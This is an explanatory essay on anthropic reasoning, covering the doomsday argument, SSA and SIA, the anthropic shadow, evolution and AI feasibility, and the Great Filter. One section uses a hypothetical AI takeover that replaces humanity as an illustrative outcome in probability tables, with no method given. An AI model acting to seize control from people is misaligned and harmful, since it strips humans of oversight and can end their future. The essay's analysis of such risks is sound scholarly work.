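Our reference class can include people who live at other times. One objection is that we could not be considering our place in history at any time but now. However, people can be wrong about the date or not know it, as in Leslie's emerald case. Distant descendants are a harder case. Leslie thought that the choice of class mattered little for the next few centuries, partly because he saw little chance that machines would think like humans in that time. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many researchers expected such machines before 2050. If they are right, the hardest borderline cases will arise within the period Leslie wanted to forecast.

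Bostrom's later theory allows you to leave these descendants out of the reference class, and your birth rank then gives no reason to expect an early end. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) doubts that the argument's dependence on a reference class counts much against it, because every inference from frequencies requires choosing how to classify cases. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the argument needs a reference class at all, but it does not show that the right class contains all humans and their remote successors.

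The calculation also goes wrong if it leaves out observers who belong in the reference class. Suppose you know that there are a million small civilisations, each with 200 billion people, and a million large ones, each with 200 trillion. Your prior credence that humanity is one of the small ones is 5%. A random observer is a thousand times more likely to belong to a given large civilisation than to a given small one, so learning that you are human multiplies the odds that humanity is large by a thousand. Everyone in a small civilisation is among its first 200 billion people, but only one in a thousand people in a large one is. Learning that you are among the first 200 billion in your civilisation therefore divides the odds by a thousand, which returns your credence that humanity is small to 5%.

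The argument also doesn't show that you personally are about to die, even though you might seem to be suspiciously early in your life if you are going to live for many more years. Your knowledge of other people's lifespans counters the argument in the same way as knowledge of the other civilisations.

Merely suspecting that aliens exist would not remove the doomsday argument, because if we don't know what share of civilisations are small, our early place is evidence that the share is large, and therefore that ours is probably small. Olum finds it strange that our prospects should depend on civilisations too far away to affect us. Bostrom answers that these civilisations affect our credences, not the physical chance of a disaster, much as a telescope image can change our beliefs about both distant and nearby matter.

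### How SIA cancels the shift

SIA offers the most direct way out. Let N be the total number of observers on some hypothesis, and let k be your birth rank, which can't be greater than N. SIA multiplies the prior by N, because a larger population gives you more chances to exist. SSA then multiplies the result by 1/N, the probability of having rank k among N people:

P(N | k) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

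In Leslie's example, the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the larger total. SIA raises them to 19,000 to 1, and updating on your birth rank brings them back to 19 to 1. The two shifts cancel exactly for any set of finite totals, as long as SSA and SIA use the same reference class.

Dennis Dieks first made this objection in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact, and Bartha and Hitchcock also defended it in 1999. Bostrom accepts the algebra but rejects SIA because of the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Leslie complained that SIA treats us as though we had once been souls hoping for a body, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there would be. Later methods don't settle the dispute. Neal's method uses neither SSA nor SIA and contains no factor of 1/N, but the method of Brewer and colleagues includes SSA's sampling step and keeps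 that factor.

### What else an early birth rank could mean

In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, a list of his work, Bostrom calls the doomsday argument "inconclusive", "although not for any trivial reason". He thinks that even if all four assumptions hold, extinction is only one of several possible conclusions.

If the prior risk is low enough, we probably have a long future even after the shift. We could also have a long future if the population shrinks. Gott's method gives a 75% chance that at most 180 billion people are still to be born. A population of 12 billion with a life expectancy of 80 years would reach that many births in 1,200 years, but a population of 12 million would take 1.2 million years. There could also be infinitely many humans, in which case every birth rank is early and it is unclear what the argument implies.

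Bostrom's remaining alternative is that humans turn into posthumans, beings so different from us that they belong in another reference class. The argument would then show only that this change is likely to happen before the number of humans grows enormously. The calculation does not distinguish this change from a catastrophe, because both end births in our reference class.

### An illustration with AI

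Suppose there are three possible futures, with figures chosen only for illustration. In the first, humanity dies out and leaves no successors, so only 200 billion observers ever exist. In the second, AI systems take over and humanity ends at the same point, but machine minds follow and bring the total number of observers to 200 trillion. In the third, humanity survives and 200 trillion humans live in all. The prior probabilities are 5%, 5% and 90%, so the total risk to humanity is 10%. This is close to the estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science of more than 10% within a decade, which *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes and criticises.

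Under SSA, you divide the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it places in your reference class. If machine minds count as observers in that class, AI takeover has as many observers as survival, and your early birth rank raises the probability only of extinction without successors. If they don't count, takeover leaves just 200 billion observers in the class, so its probability rises by the same factor as that of extinction without successors.

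| Outcome | Prior | SSA, machine minds count | SSA, machine minds don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, no successors | 5% | 98.1% | 49.6% |
| AI takeover, many machine minds | 5% | 0.1% | 49.6% |
| Human survival | 90% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Human survival becomes very unlikely whether or not machine minds count. The credence in an AI takeover, however, is about 500 times higher if they don't. Someone who excludes machine minds should think takeover about as likely as not, while someone who includes them should regard it as almost ruled out. The two disagree only about whether they could have been a machine mind, and neither has learned anything about how AI systems behave or whether people can control them.

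The result also depends on the number of AI minds. If a single AI system took over and never copied itself, it would add only one observer, so the credence in takeover would be about 49.6% whether or not we counted the system as an observer. If we sample observer-moments instead of observers, one very fast mind that ran for a long time could have the same effect as a large population.

The survival outcome is also based on the assumption that all 200 trillion people are human enough to belong in our reference class. But humans might flourish and gradually become posthumans, and the class might exclude both posthumans and machine minds. If it then holds 200 billion observers in all three futures, your birth rank is equally likely in each, and the credences stay at 5%, 5% and 90%. So the high risk to humanity in the table comes partly from assuming that a good future would contain a vast number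 of beings like us.

SIA multiplies each prior by the same number of observers that SSA divides it by, so the original 5%, 5% and 90% return whether or not machine minds count, provided the reference class is the same for both. If you included machine minds when applying SIA but left them out when applying SSA, takeover's weight would be multiplied by a thousand, and its credence would rise to about 98%.

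### More caution or less?

Leslie took the doomsday argument as a reason for greater care. He hoped that people who came to believe the risks were higher would work harder to reduce them, for example through nuclear disarmament, early warning of asteroids, and caution with high-energy physics experiments. This makes sense on his version of the argument because the posterior risk still depends on the prior. In his example, precautions that cut the prior risk from 5% to 1% would lower the posterior from 98% to 91%, raising the probability of survival from about 2% to 9%.

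The same shift also weakens one of the main reasons for prioritizing extinction risk, the number of people who might live if we avoid it. In Leslie's example, taking account of your birth rank cuts the expected number of future people from about 190 trillion to about 4 trillion. That is still about 500 times the number alive today, so the reduction alone need not change anyone's priorities.

Other work suggests that a high estimate of risk can discourage efforts to reduce it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing existential risk across a range of models. For example, if the chance of extinction is 15% in every century, humanity can expect fewer than seven more centuries even if it survives this one, so preventing extinction in any one century adds little time. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The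 Paradox of Doom*, treat extinction risk as a source of impatience and conclude that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.

Mogensen gives an anthropic argument that bears more directly on whether we should try. He starts from the common view that humanity is passing through a brief "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but hasn't yet secured its future by spreading to other planets. If so, people alive now are unusually important. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to them would make to the total value of human history. People who can affect the risk of extinction are important in this sense even if they do nothing about it.

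Suppose that ten billion people live during the time of perils, and that nobody else is as important as they are. They make up 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Under SSA, finding that you are one of them favours the smaller total by a thousand to one. With a prior of 5% on the smaller total and 95% on the larger, your credence that humanity will not last is again about 98%.

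Mogensen thinks that SIA defeats the original doomsday argument but not this one. You know that you are here now, at a place and time occupied by one person on either hypothesis. Under SSA, this fact favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, which cancels the boost that SIA gave to the larger one. It also implies that you are early enough to exist on either hypothesis, so learning your exact birth rank doesn't change your credence further. But it doesn't tell you that you are important. When you learn that, he argues, your credence shifts towards the smaller total again, and SIA provides no further boost to cancel this shift.

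Mogensen's own figures seem to undermine this step. Once you know you are early enough to exist on either hypothesis, you know you are among the first 100 billion humans. Ten billion of these are important whether or not trillions more people follow. The probability that you are important is therefore 10% on both hypotheses, so learning that you are important should leave your credences unchanged, just as learning your exact birth rank did. His argument would then be a problem only for someone who accepts SSA without SIA, and that person already faces the original doomsday argument.

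Mogensen suggests that those who do accept it can avoid concluding that the end is near by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. Perhaps the problems are too large, and the institutions too slow, for anything we do to change the odds. He compares this to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid approach. If so, we would be no more important than most people who will come after us, even if humanity lasted for millions of years.

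If we have almost no influence over the risk of extinction, as this response holds, efforts to reduce it have less expected value. Mogensen leans towards this response over accepting that extinction is near, but he does not know whether reducing extinction risk should then remain a priority. In any case, the response is of little help to someone who accepts SSA and rejects SIA, because our birth rank is about 60 billion however little influence we have, and in Leslie's example that rank is enough to raise the probability of the smaller total to 98%.

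## Catastrophe risk inferred from our survival and evolution

Researchers usually estimate the risk of a natural disaster from past ones, for example by dating craters and layers of volcanic ash to work out how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt. But anyone who makes such an estimate lives on a planet where no such event ended the lineage that led to humans. Estimates of how easily intelligence evolves have the same problem, because everyone who makes them lives on a planet where it did evolve. How much this distorts the evidence depends on whether we accept SSA or SIA and, under SSA, on the reference class.

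### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented our existence. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humans would survive it. The probability that survivors find the catastrophe in their past is then

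P(catastrophe | survivors exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

One example is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about a thousand. If such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, and humans have one chance in ten of surviving it, survivors will find one in the past million years only 9% of the time. Anyone who took 9% for the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

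The bias matters most where the evidence comes mainly from the Earth. It matters less for asteroids and supernovae, because astronomers can search for asteroids directly and watch stars explode in other galaxies. Deep history contains little evidence about most dangers from human technology, including AI, so there is little for the bias to distort. Particle accelerators are an exception. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that accelerators were safe, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it.

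### The date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, look for evidence that avoids this bias. For example, very old stars still exist, so whatever might turn a star into a black hole must be rare. This kind of evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming.

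Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation to estimate how often vacuum decay could occur. If it were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes came every 1.1 billion years on average, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed so late. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. The argument implicitly uses SSA, since it treats our planet as that of a random observer.

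The bound does not cover disasters that humans cause by inventing something new, so it gives no reassurance about AI built on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom's paper lists a hostile race of space-colonising robots among the dangers, but Earth's formation date is poor evidence about them. Adrian Kent points out in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that robots would be more likely to seize existing planets than to wait for new ones to form. If a danger threatens only existing planets, a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers is the same whenever it formed. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, which would stop later planets from forming.

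### When survival is evidence of safety

Except in special cases, SSA does not support the stronger conclusion that people often draw from the anthropic shadow, which is that surviving a danger gives you no evidence about how great it was.

Suppose a world faces a single danger, which it has a 0.9 chance of surviving on a safe hypothesis and a 0.5 chance on a risky one. You start out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, and then find yourself alive after the danger.

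If nobody lived before the danger, every observer is a survivor under both hypotheses. Under SSA, you take your own existence as given, so you are certain to be a survivor either way, and the odds stay even. Under SIA, your existence is evidence for the safe hypothesis, because observers are more likely to exist if it is true, and the odds become 1.8 to 1 in its favor.

SSA's answer here depends on how you set up the calculation. You could instead start with four possible worlds, safe or risky and with or without survivors, and rule out the two empty ones. The remaining worlds have prior probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25, so SSA also gives 1.8 to 1. This ambiguity disappears if there are many planets, each facing its own danger. Some observers then exist under either hypothesis, and all of them are survivors, so SSA leaves the odds even.

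Now suppose that equal numbers of people live before and after the danger if the world survives it, and that they all belong to your reference class. Under SSA, the probability that you find yourself after the danger is 0.9 × 1/2 on the safe hypothesis and 0.5 × 1/2 on the risky one, so survival favours the safe hypothesis by 1.8 to 1. With many such planets, the share of observers who live after the danger is 0.9/1.9 on the safe hypothesis and 0.5/1.5 on the risky one, which lowers the ratio to about 1.4 to 1.

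| Situation | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| One world, nobody before the danger | 1 to 1, or 1.8 to 1 if you start with empty worlds | 1.8 to 1 |
| Many planets, nobody before the danger | 1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| One world, equal numbers before and after | 1.8 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Many planets, equal numbers before and after | 1.4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

Jessica Taylor makes the same point about the Cold War in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. In her example, a cold war carries either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Someone who lives afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1 under either principle. The principles agree because every world that is still possible has two billion people. You could avoid this result by excluding everyone who lived before the Cold War from your reference class,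 but it is hard to see why being born earlier should exclude them.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is evidence of safety even if nobody lived before the danger. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after a long series of generations, and supposes that a supervolcano might have ended any of them. Jill lives on Mars, safe from eruptions, and knows everything Jack knows about Earth. She could have seen life on Earth end, so its survival is clearly evidence for her that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack could not have seen this, but his evidence differs from hers only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That difference has no bearing on volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

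If Jill and other Martians belong to Jack's reference class, SSA agrees, because they exist whether or not Earth survives, just as people before the danger do. Without them, a believer in SSA who takes his existence as given is back to even odds. The risk Jack assigns to volcanoes would then depend on whether anyone lives on Mars, which is awkward for SSA. Thomas doesn't accept SSA's starting point. In *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021), he defends a version of the rule that credences should match known chances, and also uses it against the doomsday argument.

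If survival counts as evidence, the historical record no longer needs a correction by a factor of 5.5. Suppose there were k eruptions in n periods and life survived them all. The probability of this record is proportional to

P<sup>k</sup> × (1 − P)<sup>n−k</sup> × Q<sup>k</sup>

Since Q<sup>k</sup> is the same for every value of P, it does not affect which value fits best, and the best estimate of P is the observed frequency, k/n. For example, if P were 1/2 and Q were 1/10, survivors would typically find one eruption in eleven periods. Yet this record is about 72 times more likely if P is 1/11. A high eruption rate makes it likely that any survivors have seen few eruptions, but it also makes it very unlikely that anyone survives. Toby Crisford makes the same argument in *Against anthropic shadow* and says that the two considerations "precisely cancel".

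Thomas also explains why Bostrom's fishing net is a misleading analogy. The catch is useless as evidence about small fish only because the size of the net's holes is normally unrelated to what is in the pond. If the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. Our existence is similarly connected to the frequency of catastrophes, because observers are more likely to arise where catastrophes are rare.

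On this view, Tegmark and Bostrom set a weaker bound than they needed to. Their method gives 95% confidence that vacuum decay happens at most once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that simply counting our region's survival since the Big Bang as evidence lengthens that interval to 4.5 billion years.

### Years of AI development without catastrophe

AI risk is like the case in which people live both before and after the danger, because tens of billions of people lived before anyone built an AI system. Any reasonable reference class that includes us also includes many of them, so the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is evidence of safety under SSA as well as SIA.

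The evidence is weak, though, for ordinary statistical reasons. If AI has carried a 10% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving five years was 59%. If the annual risk has been 0.1%, the chance was 99.5%. Surviving five years therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.7 to 1, and it barely distinguishes an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

Past survival is also mainly evidence about past systems. Someone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable AI expects the years before it to be safe, just as an optimist does, so surviving those years can't settle their disagreement. Failures that fall short of catastrophe are more informative. Everyone survives them, so Q is 1, and the anthropic shadow does not hide them even if Ćirković and colleagues are right about it.

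### Evolution and the difficulty of building AI

Selection effects also complicate an argument that human-level AI is feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do so too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that this assumes human-level intelligence evolves reasonably easily. Whether most planets with life produce it or only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> does, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

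If the universe is large enough to contain observers whether intelligence evolves easily or not, this case is the same as the one with many planets and no observers before the danger. With evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, SSA leaves the odds unchanged. SIA favours easy intelligence by a factor of up to 10<sup>1000</sup>, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence to the contrary, as in the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. However, SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because humans appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no aliens, and fewer observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably.

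SSA lets us learn from things that our existence did not require. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and we initially consider the two equally likely. Finding it on Earth then favours the higher figure by 100 to 1.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, provides similar evidence about intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use independently. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system therefore probably does not take extraordinary luck.

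This evidence doesn't cover every step. The common ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once on Earth and might have been very hard to evolve. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human-level intelligence. No other lineage has reached that level, but this is weak evidence that the last stage is hard. The first species to get there may prevent others from following, and humans have already driven many species to extinction.

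The timing of evolution is also evidence, though mixed. Brandon Carter argued that the typical time for intelligence to evolve has no obvious link to how long a planet stays habitable, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It is therefore probably much longer, which would mean intelligence evolved on Earth in time only by luck.

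However, the timing of our evolution limits how many improbable steps it involved. Suppose evolution had to complete n hard steps in order, each of which would typically take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of finishing by time t is proportional to t<sup>n</sup>, so if there are many steps, nearly all the planets where evolution completes them do so close to the end of that period. Earth probably had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when we evolved. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did, compared with about one in three billion if there were a hundred steps. The same model implies at most one hard step since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago.

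Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SSA the evidence moderately supports the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Even so, they estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could reduce the computation needed by avoiding much of evolution's waste, but nobody knew by how much.

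AI progress since 2012 provides more direct evidence. Engineers have built systems that hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, without repeating evolution. We would still have been here to observe the result if they had failed, so no selection effect weakens this evidence. However, it does not show that intelligence evolves easily, because these systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, which was not available during evolution.

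### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson uses the term Great Filter for whatever stops most dead matter from producing a civilisation that colonises the galaxy. The main barrier may be behind us, for example if life rarely begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours nearly always destroy themselves.

Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argues that SIA favours a barrier ahead of us. Suppose that one planet in a billion produces a civilisation that spreads through space. If the barrier is behind us, perhaps only one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and every civilisation that does so spreads. If it is ahead, perhaps one planet in ten reaches our stage, and one in a hundred million of those civilisations spreads. The sky looks equally empty in both cases, but the second has a hundred million times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA favours it by that factor. SIA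 cancels the original doomsday argument but creates a new one. Hanson wrote in *Very Bad News* that this argument had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores the galaxy's age, which we know roughly. If civilisations like ours have only recently become possible, the sky could be empty because none has had time to spread. Another objection is that SIA also favours the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation, because simulations could contain enormous numbers of people with our experiences. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* contends that the argument for a barrier ahead then loses its force, since an empty simulated sky need not reflect what happens to real civilisations.

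Even if Grace's argument works, an AI takeover is a poor candidate for the barrier. AI systems that could defeat their makers could probably also spread between the stars, where we might see them. Grace infers that SIA and the empty sky should together lower our credence in AI capable of interstellar travel. An AI disaster could still be the barrier, but only if the machines almost always broke down soon afterwards or did not spread.

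SSA depends on the share of observers who are in our position, so it does not favour a million civilisations at our stage over one. It can still favour a barrier ahead of us, for the same reason as in the doomsday argument, if our reference class includes the later members of civilisations that spread. Otherwise, it favours neither a barrier ahead of us nor one behind us. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace reports that SIA, SSA and Neal's method "basically agree" on larger barriers ahead, but she notes in her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), that SSA gives different results with some parameters.

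SSA can also count against populous alien civilisations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* models civilisations that expand through space. In its analysis, SIA strongly favours a universe with many of them, though they are unlikely to become visible from Earth for a very long time. SSA gives more credence to humanity being alone when the reference class is observers in all intelligent civilisations. If machine minds also count as observers, SSA makes it less likely that AI has spread widely elsewhere; otherwise, the main evidence against such a spread is that we see no sign of it.
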